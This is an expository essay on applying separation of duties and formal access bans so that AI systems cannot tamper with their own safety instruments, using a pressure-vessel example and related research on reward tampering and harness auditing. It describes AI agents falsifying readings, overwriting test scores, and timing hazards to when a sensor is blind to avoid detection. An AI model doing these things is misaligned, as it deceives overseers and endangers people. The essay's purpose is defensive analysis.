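# Keeping AI systems away from their own safety instruments through separation of duties

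## Safety instruments, tampering and the idea of separating duties

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can both carry out a step and check or approve it. Accountants have long used it against fraud, and computer security adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s. In AI safety, it applies to safety instruments, which are the sensors, logs, test graders and other measuring channels that people rely on to decide whether an AI system meets a safety requirement. An AI system that can alter those instruments can look safe without being safe. Under separation of duties, the acting AI system (the one people use the instruments to check) cannot affect them, and a separate maintainer, human or automated, calibrates, tests, repairs and replaces them.

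### A pressure vessel

Suppose an AI system runs a heated pressure vessel in a chemical plant and adjusts the heat to make as much product as it can. A pressure transmitter, which turns pressure into an electrical signal, triggers an automatic shutdown when the pressure passes a fixed limit. The shutdown cuts the heat and brings the vessel to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot occur even without further measurement. A contractor tests the transmitter once a year. Between tests it can fail without anyone noticing, for instance by freezing at an ordinary reading, and at any given moment there is a 0.4% probability that it has failed undetected. This arrangement is ordinary, though the 0.4% is only illustrative.

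The 0.4% depends on the contractor as much as on the hardware. If hidden failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per year and each stays hidden until the next annual test, each lasts half a year on average, and the transmitter is not working for a fraction λ/2 of the time. Setting λ/2 = 0.004 gives λ = 0.008, or one hidden failure in 125 years of operation. Testing the same transmitter every two years would raise the 0.4% to 0.8%. The calculation also assumes that the test catches every failure and that the contractor repairs the transmitter immediately.

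### What a proof about the world rests on

How would anyone prove that this vessel is safe? Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee comes out of three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. Formally it is a function m that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the designers often don't know the right distribution, and committing to one would overstate their knowledge.
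- A *safety specification* is a precise statement of the property that the system must satisfy in the world model. It is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model m and a policy π, where a policy is the rule by which the AI system chooses actions from its past observations and actions. For the vessel, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the pressure stays below the vessel's rating for a year.
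- A *verifier* is a procedure that computes or bounds ψ(π, m). Its output may be a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set, which ideally reflects a collective decision about acceptable risk.

The world model, m, generates both the state and the observation, so it includes any claim about how an instrument's reading relates to the real pressure. The policy has access only to observations, but the specification concerns the state. A proof about the vessel therefore depends on a single premise linking the two, that the transmitter's reading tracks the pressure except for 0.4% of the time. The verifier takes this premise as given. If somebody later adjusts the transmitter to read a third too low, the vessel can burst even though the proof is still mathematically valid.

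Dalrymple and colleagues state that their guarantees hold relative to the world model. They suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the model has become inaccurate, then handing over to a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. This seems right for many kinds of modelling error, but it works less well for a corrupted instrument, because the signs of trouble also arrive through instruments. For example, a monitor cannot distinguish a vessel at low pressure from one whose only pressure transmitter wrongly reads low.

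They also show how to carry doubt about the model into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that bound falls to about 37% over 10,000 steps. Test records can supply a value for ε when errors come from wear and corrosion, but not when they come from interference by the acting AI system. A transmitter that reads low lets the vessel run hotter and make more product, so an AI system that maximises output and can reach the transmitter has a reason to make it read low, whether or not anyone would call that malice. How often the reading is wrong then depends on the policy, so the 0.4%, which comes from a history of accidental failures, no longer applies.

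### Maintenance and falsification as the same act

Forbidding tampering is difficult because tampering is hard to define. The instrument settings, written Θ, are everything that determines how an instrument turns the state of the world into a reading, including its calibration, position, power, wiring and software. Tampering is a change to Θ after which the readings no longer track what the instrument is meant to measure. For example, slightly lowering a pressure transmitter's zero point is recalibration if the transmitter had drifted upwards, but tampering if it had been accurate. The technician makes the same movements and sends the same command in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the true pressure, which takes another instrument to measure.

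In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI system, or agent, learns to maximise a numerical reward. A program usually computes the reward from observations of the world, so the agent can score well by corrupting the observations. They write an observation as O = O(S; Θ), a function of the state S and the settings Θ, and count it as tampering when the agent moves Θ outside an intended range. They allow a range because some changes to Θ are legitimate, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows.

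They also point out that holding a picture in front of the camera doesn't change the camera's relation to the full state of the world, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. To count the picture as tampering, they define the relation in terms of the *task-relevant* features of the state. Somebody therefore has to decide which features are task-relevant, as well as which settings are acceptable.

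Specifying the intended range of each setting is difficult even for one transmitter. If an engineer allows the zero point to move by 1% either way, an AI system that gains from low readings could hold the transmitter at the bottom of that band all year, which ordinary drift would not do, and never leave the intended range. Several settings, each within its own limits, can combine into a large error. Heavier smoothing of the signal removes noise but also delays the response to a sudden rise in pressure. The right ranges also shift whenever the plant changes its product or the vessel ages, so the engineer has to keep restating them. For a log or a software grader, where Θ is thousands of lines of code, it isn't clear what a range would be.

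### Defining tampering by the broken obligation

The most detailed recent attempt at a definition comes from software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that runs a language model, gives it tools, scores its work and keeps the records. Such an agent proposes a change to the harness, tries the new version on tasks and keeps the version that does best. Most changes are real improvements. In the paper's opening example, a long and mostly harmless change contains two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it.

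To apply their definition, an auditor compares the code before and after the change and asks which obligation the change breaks. The definition does not refer to ranges or to the agent's intentions. The taxonomy's two axes are the role of the affected code (execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later versions) and a list of seven obligations. The obligations carry over to physical instruments fairly well, and the right-hand column lists the corresponding breaches for the pressure vessel.

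| Obligation | Condition that must hold | A breach at the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the inference that people draw from it | A transmitter on a side pipe that lags behind the vessel |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the value or event it stands for | A log entry of 8 bar when the transmitter sent 11 |
| Procedural integrity | Changes and computations follow the governing procedure | Ten-minute averaging in the shutdown logic, with no review |
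| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within the permitted boundary | A write to the transmitter's configuration without permission |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required identity and contents | An altered calibration certificate |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries its correct source and version | Another vessel's readings under this vessel's name |
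| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when someone judges | An annual test report without the high-pressure test |

The conditions improve on an intended range because an auditor who finds a breach can name the condition that failed. But "the governing procedure" and "the permitted boundary" exist only where somebody has written them down, and to judge measurement validity the auditor must know what inference people draw from the number. Somebody still has to define what is proper, though they can now do it separately for each condition.

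It is also unclear how reliably anyone can apply the definition. To test this, Wang and colleagues took recorded harness changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model plant pairs of edits in them. Both edits in a pair are in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, correctly judged whether an edit was tampering 90.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Naming the broken obligation was much harder, and no prompted model did so correctly in more than 52.3% of cases, with missed edits counted as wrong answers.

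When the auditors had to find the bad edits themselves, GPT 5.6 Sol did best, locating 86.7% of them while wrongly flagging 9.3% of the harmless twins. A small model with special training found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless twins, so it came close to flagging every edit. The best of these results are good for a research tool but weak as a foundation for a safety guarantee. An auditor that misses 13% of planted tampering leaves a far larger gap than a transmitter that is dead 0.4% of the time, and the generator that planted these edits was under no pressure to evade the particular auditor.

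Wang and colleagues then ran an auditor over the published records of real systems. It reported at least one finding in 84.6% of iterations for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM and 18.3% for AFlow, all of which search for better agent designs or workflows. The share was 29.6% for ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness. These percentages are uncertain because the auditor, GPT 5.6 Luna, was a cheaper model that had found 74.9% of the planted edits and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, and people checked only a sample of its output. A single false alarm marks a whole iteration, so if each change held three harmless edits that were as likely to be flagged as the harmless ones in the test, false alarms alone would mark about 18% of iterations, roughly the same as AFlow's rate. Ordinary edits are probably less confusing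 than the test edits, and false alarms are a much less plausible explanation for rates above 60%.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some breaches from the first ten iterations survived runs of 80 to 100 iterations, and the final best agents carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 findings, respectively. This is roughly what one would expect from a process that selects on measured performance, since an edit that inflates the measurement is more likely to survive. Half of the findings in HyperAgents concerned procedural integrity, while almost half of those in AFlow concerned provenance, so an auditor built to detect one kind of breach would miss many in other systems. The paper calls for remedies including tamper-proof evaluation channels, which would put some of the code out of the agent's reach.

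### Forbidding access instead

An access ban requires that the acting AI system have no causal route to the instrument settings, a condition that a causal model of Θ can make exact. Nobody has to decide whether a given adjustment was a recalibration or a falsification, because the AI system may make neither. An inspector of the pressure vessel would look for a path from the AI system to the transmitter's configuration, without needing to know the true pressure.

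Everitt and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of answer. They do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to scale indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents for which tampering is not a useful way to get reward. The objection is serious, because a ban protects only as far as it can be enforced against the particular system, but it is less clearly a reason to drop the ban. Their own designs depend on assumptions about the agent and its environment that, as they acknowledge, may not fully hold in practice, and a barrier around the transmitter would still be useful if one of those assumptions failed.

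A ban also means that someone other than the AI system, such as a contractor, has to recalibrate the transmitters when they drift. The contractor still has to decide what counts as an honest adjustment, but earns nothing extra when the vessel runs hot.

### From the ledger to the access list

Bookkeepers adopted separation of duties to prevent theft. A clerk who can both prepare a payment voucher and issue the cheque can pay a supplier who doesn't exist. If a different clerk issues the cheque, the fraud needs an accomplice. The same clerk may still prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as no one issues a cheque for a voucher they prepared.

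In computing, Saltzer and Schroeder described a closely related rule, "separation of privilege", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, and they credited Roger Needham with pointing out that this is relevant to computers. Shostack reproduces the reasoning in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. The two keys can be given to different people, programs or organisations, after which "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection. At the vessel, a recalibration might need both the contractor's password and a physical key from the plant's engineer.

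Saltzer and Schroeder also define "complete isolation", in which neither information nor control can flow between compartments. An access ban is narrower because it only has to stop the AI system from influencing the transmitter. The system may still read the transmitter, and may well need to.

The bookkeeping rule itself entered computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared commercial with military security policy. Military policy was mainly about secrecy. *Commercial Security*, a summary of their argument, gives their view that in most commercial systems the integrity of information matters more than its confidentiality, and that separation of function is an important way to protect it. The paper drew enough attention to prompt a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in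 Computer Information Systems* records the event as a foundation for defining a model of information integrity. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then still the National Bureau of Standards.)

*Commercial Security* also describes a check made outside the computer, in which a company counts its stock and money and compares both with its records. Calibration checks a transmitter in the same way, by comparing its reading with that of a reference gauge. The analogy is imperfect because pressure, unlike stock, cannot be seen, so one instrument can only be checked with another, which somebody also has to look after.

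The rule is now routine. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards also known as SP 800-53, includes it as control AC-5. An organisation that applies the control identifies and documents the duties that need separating, and sets its access permissions to match. In an example that bears directly on safety instruments, NIST says that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. For the vessel, this means that whoever grants the AI system its permissions should not also be in charge of the log that would show those permissions being misused.

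In the same discussion, NIST describes the benefit as a lower risk of abuse "without collusion", so the protection weakens if the separate parties cooperate. NIST adds that because violations can span several systems, organisations should consider all the systems together when they write their policy. For example, an AI system with no access to the transmitter, but with write access to the software that schedules the contractor's annual visit, could double the 0.4% by postponing the test for a year.

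## Writing the ban as a formal specification

The ban has to be stated in terms of causes so that it covers indirect effects. For example, an AI system can postpone the contractor's visit through a calendar, and a list of permissions for the transmitter would not show this. Most of the notation comes from the model that Everitt and colleagues built for reward tampering.

### Which path to forbid

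The model applies the equation O = O(S; Θ) over a series of steps. At each step t, the AI system takes an action, and the next state and settings can both depend on the present state and that action. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

They illustrate this with a robot on a grid, which earns reward for the diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area. The camera covers four squares, and stepping on one particular tile adds a fake diamond to the image. The robot earns the most by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal. It only walks, whether it is fetching diamonds or faking them, but its steps affect S when it fetches them and Θ when it fakes them.

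A ban on every directed path from the action to the reading would be too strict. It would prevent the AI system from falsifying the reading, but it would also stop the instrument from measuring the results of the AI system's actions, which is its purpose. A pressure transmitter that satisfied the ban would give the same reading whether the AI system doubled the heat or turned it off. The same problem arises in software. Classical integrity requires that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted outputs, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) points out that a useful AI agent violates this by design. For example, an agent that pays an invoice takes the amount from the invoice, which an attacker may have written.

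A workable rule allows the path action → S → O, in which heat raises the pressure and the pressure raises the reading. It forbids every directed path from an action to Θ, including the direct arrow, such as a write to the transmitter's configuration, and action → S → Θ, such as heat that slowly bakes the transmitter's seals. The rule does not cover lightning damage to the transmitter, because the AI system does not control the weather. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cuts the same two arrows only in the objective that the AI system optimises, which removes the incentive to influence Θ but not the ability.

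### Three versions of the ban

The **path rule** requires that the causal graph contain no directed path from any action to the settings at any time. An inspector who has the graph can check this without knowing any probabilities. The difficult part is getting the graph right. Everitt and colleagues explain that an arrow means only that one variable *can* depend on another, whereas the absence of any directed path means that it cannot. Every missing arrow is therefore a factual claim about the plant. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. For a causal graph, this means drawing an arrow whenever there is doubt about whether one belongs.

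Taken literally, the path rule also forbids some ordinary maintenance. If the contractor comes early because the readings look odd, a path runs from the AI system's action through the pressure, the reading and the contractor to Θ. A contractor who keeps to a fixed schedule doesn't create that path, but leaves a suspect transmitter in place until the next visit.

**The distribution rule** requires the probability distribution P(Θ₁, …, Θₙ) over the whole history of settings to be the same under every policy π. Checking each day separately would miss some interference. If every transmitter is dead for a day or two each year, or if one in 250 is dead all year, the chance that a given transmitter is dead on a given day is about 0.4% in both cases. An AI system that could turn the first pattern into the second would therefore pass a day-by-day check.

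This is a form of *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced to computer security in the early 1980s. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) gives the original wording, in which an agent u interferes with an agent v if "what u does can affect what v can observe or do". *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) restates it for a machine with several input and output channels. For secrecy, two sequences of inputs that differ only in the secret inputs must produce the same public outputs. For protection against untrusted data, which is the case that matters here, two sequences that differ only in the untrusted inputs must produce the same protected outputs. The AI system's actions are the untrusted inputs, and Θ is the protected output.

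Tschantz and colleagues also prove that interference exists exactly when one party's inputs can have a causal effect on the other's outputs while all other inputs stay fixed. If an engineer counts the contractor's commands among those other inputs, the test holds them fixed, and an AI system that talks the contractor into lowering the zero point would pass. The distribution rule would catch this because it lets the contractor react to whatever the AI system does.

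The **bounded rule** requires that the probability of each event on an agreed list, such as "the transmitter is dead" or "the transmitter reads more than 0.2 bar low", differ by at most ε between any two policies. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (2018) relaxes noninterference similarly for programs that might reveal a secret through their running time. It allows runs with different secrets to differ in duration by up to ε, because exact equality would be unreasonable when measurements are noisy.

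The rule covers only an agreed list of events because a rule about every conceivable event would be almost as strict as the distribution rule. If extra heat always moved the zero point by a harmless 0.001 bar, the event "the zero point has moved by 0.001 bar" would go from impossible to certain. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes in the settings matter, and this brings back part of the intended range that the ban was supposed to avoid.

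The value of ε also needs to be small compared with 0.4%, not just with 1. With ε at one percentage point, the transmitter could be dead 1.4% of the time, three and a half times as often as before. If the AI system can raise the chance of a failure by even one in a million each hour, it can add almost 0.9 percentage points over a year of 8,760 hours, so the rule should set ε for the whole period between tests.

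### How the three compare in strength

The path rule implies the distribution rule. The probability of a complete history is a product with one factor for each variable, the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes. The policy appears only in the factors for actions. Summing the product over every variable except the settings gives the probability of a history of settings. In this sum, the factors of any variable that is not a direct or indirect cause of the settings sum to one and drop out. Under the path rule no action is a cause of the settings, so all the action factors drop out and the probability does not depend on the policy. The distribution rule implies the bounded rule for any ε, since a difference of zero is always small enough.

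The implications do not hold in reverse. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that if a causal graph separates two variables, they are independent whatever the probabilities. If the graph connects them, they are dependent for some choices of probabilities, but not necessarily all. For example, if a transmitter has a network port that ignores every command, the graph shows a path, but the path is harmless because it has no effect.

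A less harmless case involves two shutdown transmitters, one of which reads low. A hidden coin toss selects one of them for each day's run, and the AI system has a switch that swaps them before the run starts. However it uses the switch, the low-reading transmitter ends up in service half the time, so the distribution rule holds. Yet on any given day, flipping the switch changes which transmitter protects the vessel. If the AI system finds a way to learn the toss results, it can choose the low-reading transmitter every time. The distribution rule therefore depends on the coin toss staying hidden, whereas the path rule forbids the switch either way.

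| Rule | A network port that ignores commands | The switch and the hidden coin | Process heat that raises the chance of a dead transmitter from 0.4% to 0.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Distribution rule | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Bounded rule, with ε at 0.1 percentage points | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A real plant can probably meet only the bounded rule strictly, because the AI system's machinery and the transmitter share air, vibration and often a power supply. The path rule still seems the better standard for digital connections, because engineers can list and remove them. For heat and vibration, engineers would have to estimate ε.

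### Why one plant's log cannot settle the matter

Anyone with a complete and honest record of a single run can check that the pressure never exceeded the rating. Such a record is not enough to check the distribution rule or the bounded rule. If a transmitter dies in March, that is compatible with both perfect compliance and sabotage, and telling them apart depends on how often transmitters would have died under other policies. Requirements that relate several runs are called *hyperproperties*, a notion that *HyperPCTL* (2018) credits to Clarkson and Schneider. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) notes that many such requirements cannot be expressed as properties of single runs. An alarm on one vessel can catch a particular forbidden command, but it cannot establish that the distribution of Θ is the same under every policy.

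One alternative is an experiment. Tschantz and colleagues studied websites that collect data about visitors, where the analyst cannot inspect the program. They proved that no sound method of detecting information flow exists in that setting, so they used randomised experiments and statistical tests. At the plant, a company could randomly assign some vessels to the AI system and others to a simple fixed controller, then compare how many transmitters fail the annual test. Without interference, about 0.8% should fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI system had doubled this rate, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need roughly 2,900 transmitters in each group. Even then, the experiment would test only the policy that the AI system followed during the trial, while the ban covers every policy.

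The other option is to check the rule in the world model. Researchers often use a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of each possible next state. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces a logic that can compare what happens under different policies, which it calls schedulers. The logic can express probabilistic noninterference, but no algorithm can decide every statement in it.

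Narrower questions are much easier. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms, often fast, for properties that compare the probabilities of reaching particular states. One such property is that any two schedulers reach a given state with roughly the same probability. The bounded rule for the event "the transmitter is dead" has this form. The check finds the highest and lowest probabilities that any scheduler can achieve and takes the difference. It errs on the side of caution because schedulers in these models see the full state, including whether the transmitter works, and so are at least as well informed as a real AI system.

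One of their worked examples, von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, shows why a tolerance is useful. The method is to toss the coin twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. In the example, an adversary chooses the bias of every toss between 59% and 61%. Exact fairness is then no longer guaranteed, but the probabilities of the two outcomes stay within 0.1 of each other (the worst gap is about 0.04). A check that accepted only exact equality would reject this nearly fair coin as well as a badly biased one.

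Once a verifier has proved that the ban holds for all policies in the world model, developers can retrain or replace the AI system without repeating the proof, provided the new system has the same connections to the plant. This is a considerable advantage over a proof about one policy. However, a world model that leaves out the route from process heat to the transmitter will satisfy the ban because that route is missing. For software, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves step by step a related isolation property, that an agent cannot change a protected system while a given routine runs.

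### Acting only when the transmitter is blind

Even a perfect ban on influencing Θ leaves a serious gap. The transmitter is "blind" when it has failed unnoticed and its reading no longer follows the pressure. It is blind 0.4% of the time, and under the distribution rule this holds whatever the AI system does. A "hazard" occurs when the pressure passes the limit. If hazards occur independently of transmitter faults, 0.4% of them, or one in 250, go unmeasured. The other 249 trigger the shutdown and appear in the log, so the company soon learns of the problem.

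Now suppose the AI system can tell when the transmitter is blind and overheats the vessel only then. None of the hazards are measured, so none appear in the log. The AI system has not changed Θ, and the transmitter is still blind 0.4% of the time. If the AI system ran 1,000 such vessels, about four would have blind transmitters at any moment, and it could overheat only those four.

The size of the error depends on how often hazards would occur. Suppose an engineer expects the AI system's policy to push the pressure past the limit 1% of the time. Assuming independence, the engineer multiplies 1% by 0.4% and predicts about 21 minutes of unmeasured hazard a year. An AI system that times hazards for when the transmitter is blind can reach the full 0.4%, which is about 35 hours a year, or 100 times as much. The ban does guarantee a ceiling of 0.4%, since unmeasured hazards can only happen while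 the transmitter is blind. A verifier that uses this ceiling instead of the product needs no assumption about what the AI system knows. But 35 hours a year is a poor guarantee for a vessel that can burst in minutes.

An AI system would not need special access to exploit this. If a transmitter has frozen at an ordinary reading, the AI system can detect the fault as soon as it raises the heat and the reading does not change. It also would not need a plan to deceive anyone. If its training penalised every shutdown and rewarded output, it could learn that extra heat brings no penalty when the reading does not move.

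The ban misses this problem because it concerns causal effects, and the problem comes from information flow. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) draws this distinction in general terms. Measuring a causal effect requires intervening on the source, and observation alone measures only correlations. Intervening on the AI system's actions would not change the transmitter's faults. The actions and faults are still correlated, because information flows from Θ through the reading to the AI system. Every arrow on that route points towards the action, and the path rule covers only arrows leading away from it.

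The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives a way to tell when an AI system would benefit from such information. An agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable if seeing it before acting would strictly raise the best reward the agent can expect. Suppose that running the vessel too hot for a day adds one unit of reward if no shutdown follows, and that a shutdown takes away 20. An AI system that knows nothing about the transmitter expects to lose almost 20 units by running hot, so it doesn't. One that can see Θ runs hot only on blind days and gains 0.004 units a day on average. The gain is tiny but positive, so the incentive exists. According to the paper, an agent that cannot see a variable directly may infer it from what it can see, or find a way to look, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

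Dongol describes a related failure in software. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice and later sends a trusted "cancel", but an attacker delays the payment until after the cancellation. Only the order of the trusted inputs and the payment differs from an honest run, so comparing the effects alone does not detect the attack. Dongol therefore compares the trusted inputs and effects in sequence. The analogous step for the vessel is to constrain Θ and the AI system's behaviour together, because a condition on Θ alone cannot capture when the hazards occur.

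### A limit on what the AI system knows

Let hₜ stand for everything that the AI system has observed and done up to step t. The gap closes if

P(Θₜ | hₜ) = P(Θₜ) for every history hₜ that can occur.

In words, the AI system cannot infer anything about the transmitter's present condition from what it has seen. Its next action depends only on hₜ and perhaps on its own random numbers, so the action is independent of whether the transmitter is blind. A hazard that the action causes is therefore no more likely to go unmeasured than one that occurs by chance on the same date.

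Knowing the date still gives the AI system a small advantage. The chance that the transmitter is blind rises from almost zero just after the annual test to about 0.8% just before the next one. An AI system that saved all its hazards for the last day could therefore double the unmeasured share, even if it could not see the transmitter at all.

The condition is again a hyperproperty, but it now involves conditional probabilities. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) notes that logics like HyperPCTL cannot refer to these and introduces one that can. For example, the new logic can express that a protected history of inputs gives no additional information about the next output once the public history is fixed. The condition on the transmitter has the same form, since it requires that the AI system's history give no additional information about Θ once the date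 is fixed.

An engineer could also set a weaker requirement, that the AI system's observations never raise the probability that the transmitter is blind above some number δ. At most a fraction δ of the hazards the system causes would then go unmeasured. With annual tests, δ cannot be lower than 0.8%. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) suggests another measure. It treats noninterference as a case of opacity, in which an observer can never be certain that a hidden fact is true, and calculates how often a run reveals the fact. In its example, two systems both leak, but one reveals the fact in a quarter of runs and the other in three quarters. For the vessel, the corresponding number is the share of blind periods in which the AI system could work out that the transmitter was blind. If the system could see the frozen reading, that share would be close to 100%.

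So the AI system probably shouldn't read the shutdown transmitter, even though the access ban permits it. The system needs pressure readings to run the vessel, but those can come from a second transmitter that has no role in the shutdown. If the two transmitters fail independently, the system can learn the pressure from the second without learning whether the first is blind.

Even this works only until the first hazard. If the AI system lets the pressure pass the limit and no shutdown follows, it has learned that the shutdown transmitter is blind and can overheat the vessel freely until the next test. But it has to take a large risk to find out, because on an average day the first attempt has a 99.6% probability of triggering the shutdown. This probability matters most for a vessel that might burst on the first attempt. One drawback is that an AI system that cannot tell when the transmitter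 is blind also cannot report the fault.

### Where the instrument ends

All three versions of the ban assume that someone has already divided the world into S and Θ. The equation O = O(S; Θ) does not determine this division. If an engineer puts everything into S, including the transmitter's wiring, Θ is empty and the ban holds trivially. If everything goes into Θ, the ban forbids the AI system from doing anything. Everitt and colleagues let S cover the task-relevant features and anything else Θ does not capture, so in practice the designer decides what belongs in each.

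The choice between Θ and S can determine whether the AI system complies, even though the plant is the same. Suppose process heat warms the transmitter's electronics along with the vessel, and each extra degree lowers the reading by 0.02 bar. If the temperature of the electronics belongs to Θ, the AI system breaks the path rule the first time it turns on the heat. If it belongs to S, the AI system complies with all three rules, but it can warm the electronics by 40 degrees and lower the reading by 0.8 bar, so that a shutdown set for 10 bar happens at 10.8 bar.

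The picture held in front of a camera raises the same difficulty. A picture is an object in the world, and a robot is supposed to move such objects, so a natural description puts the picture in S and the ban permits the robot to move it. Θ could instead include whatever stands between the lens and the room, but then the robot would violate the ban by carrying a box past the camera.

Let G be the set of settings that count as healthy. A division is adequate if, whenever Θ is in G, the reading stays within a stated tolerance of the true pressure in every state the AI system can bring about. Under the distribution rule, the probability that Θ is in G is the same for every policy, say 99.6%. So at an average moment, the reading has at least a 99.6% probability of being within tolerance, whatever the AI system does. A safety proof needs this premise, which depends on both the ban and an adequate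 division.

With the temperature in S, the heated transmitter fails this test for any tolerance below 0.8 bar. The engineer can either move the temperature into Θ and insulate the transmitter until the remaining effect is below ε, or leave the temperature in S and buy a transmitter that compensates for its own temperature. The camera also fails, because its settings are healthy while the image is wrong. A fence that keeps the robot away from the lens might fix this.

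Someone still has to choose the tolerance, decide what counts as healthy and work out which states the AI system can bring about. Everitt and colleagues suggest defining the relation between a feature and its observation by how an intervention on the feature would change the observation, though they acknowledge that this is loose. This definition exposes the picture, because moving a real diamond no longer changes the image. The test is less decisive for the heated transmitter, whose reading still rises by 1 bar when the true pressure does, but stays 0.8 bar too low. The engineer therefore has to specify the correct reading for each pressure as well as the correct response to a change.

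This takes the same kind of judgement that made tampering hard to define, but under better conditions. The engineer draws the line once for each design, before the AI system starts work, instead of judging every adjustment, and other people can review the decision. When in doubt, the engineer can also put more into Θ, which makes the ban stricter and usually more burdensome, but not less safe.

Dongol's approach compares a system with a reference system instead of a written policy, but the engineer still has to draw the line. Every behaviour that an attacker can cause must be one that the reference could also show for the same trusted inputs. For the vessel, the reference could be an identical plant with a sealed transmitter. If the comparison covered only readings, a falsified reading of 8 bar would pass, because the reference plant also reads 8 bar when it runs cooler. Dongol's criterion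 likewise accepts an injected instruction to pay a different person, since an ordinary invoice could have named that person. To reject the falsified reading, the comparison would have to cover the true pressure too. The engineer would then have to specify whether the sealed transmitter in the reference plant also warms up with the vessel, which is again the choice between S and Θ.

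## Enforcing the ban in software and hardware

A formal ban lists the causal routes that must not exist, and engineers then have to build a plant without them. At the pressure vessel, the acting AI system runs on a computer whose control software sends commands over a network to the heater. The shutdown transmitter has its own electronics, wiring and housing. Engineers can put a barrier at any of these points, starting with the software that carries out the AI system's commands.

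### A proof over every possible action

AI agents act through an *agentic framework*, ordinary software that turns a model's output into file operations, network requests and other effects. The workshop paper *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving that this software is safe without assuming anything about the model. It compares this to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what made the pressure rise.

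The proof treats the AI system as a procedure with no contents that can return any value of the type Action. This type is a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts, with their arguments. For the vessel, it might contain "set the heater to x kilowatts", "read the process transmitter" and "send the operator a message". Because the procedure is empty, the proof cannot rely on the AI system's training, goals or intelligence, and must hold for every possible sequence of actions.

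The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where s is the software's state before the step, a is the action, e is the *boundary event* (the effect that the framework emits) and s′ is the state afterwards. At the vessel, Π could require that every outgoing command go to the heater controller, so a write to the transmitter's configuration would violate it. When the framework rejects an action, it emits an event with no effect, which the policy allows.

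There are two things to prove:

- **Abstract havoc safety.** A simplified model of the framework satisfies the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. ("Havoc" is the term in program verification for letting a value be anything.)
- **Boundary-event refinement.** The working framework behaves like the simplified model. The two start in corresponding states. For every step the framework can take, the model has a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. If the model's step satisfies the model's policy, the framework's step must satisfy the framework's policy.

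The theorem is that if both obligations hold, every step of the framework satisfies the policy, regardless of what chooses the actions. Any run of the framework starts in a state that corresponds to the model's starting state, so its first step has a matching step in the model. After that step the two are again in corresponding states, so the second step also has a match, and so on. These matching steps form a run of the model with exactly the same actions. Every step of that run is safe by the first obligation, so every step of the framework's run is safe by the second. Moon and Varshney checked this argument with Dafny, a language and tool for machine-checked proofs about programs.

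The simplified model is useful because working code is complicated. For the vessel, the model might be a single rule, "forward heater commands and drop everything else", while the working code also handles timeouts and retries. If the retry routine could resend a command without checking its destination, the second obligation would be false and Dafny would not accept a proof of it.

For commands that pass through the framework, this can establish the path rule, under which no action can lead to a change in Θ. It also doesn't require comparing different runs, because Π applies to one step at a time. But the proof doesn't cover the later effects of a permitted command. For example, "Set the heater to 90 kilowatts" is a legitimate event even if the heat disturbs the transmitter. The proof also doesn't cover the meaning of a message, so the AI system could still send the operator a misleading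 one.

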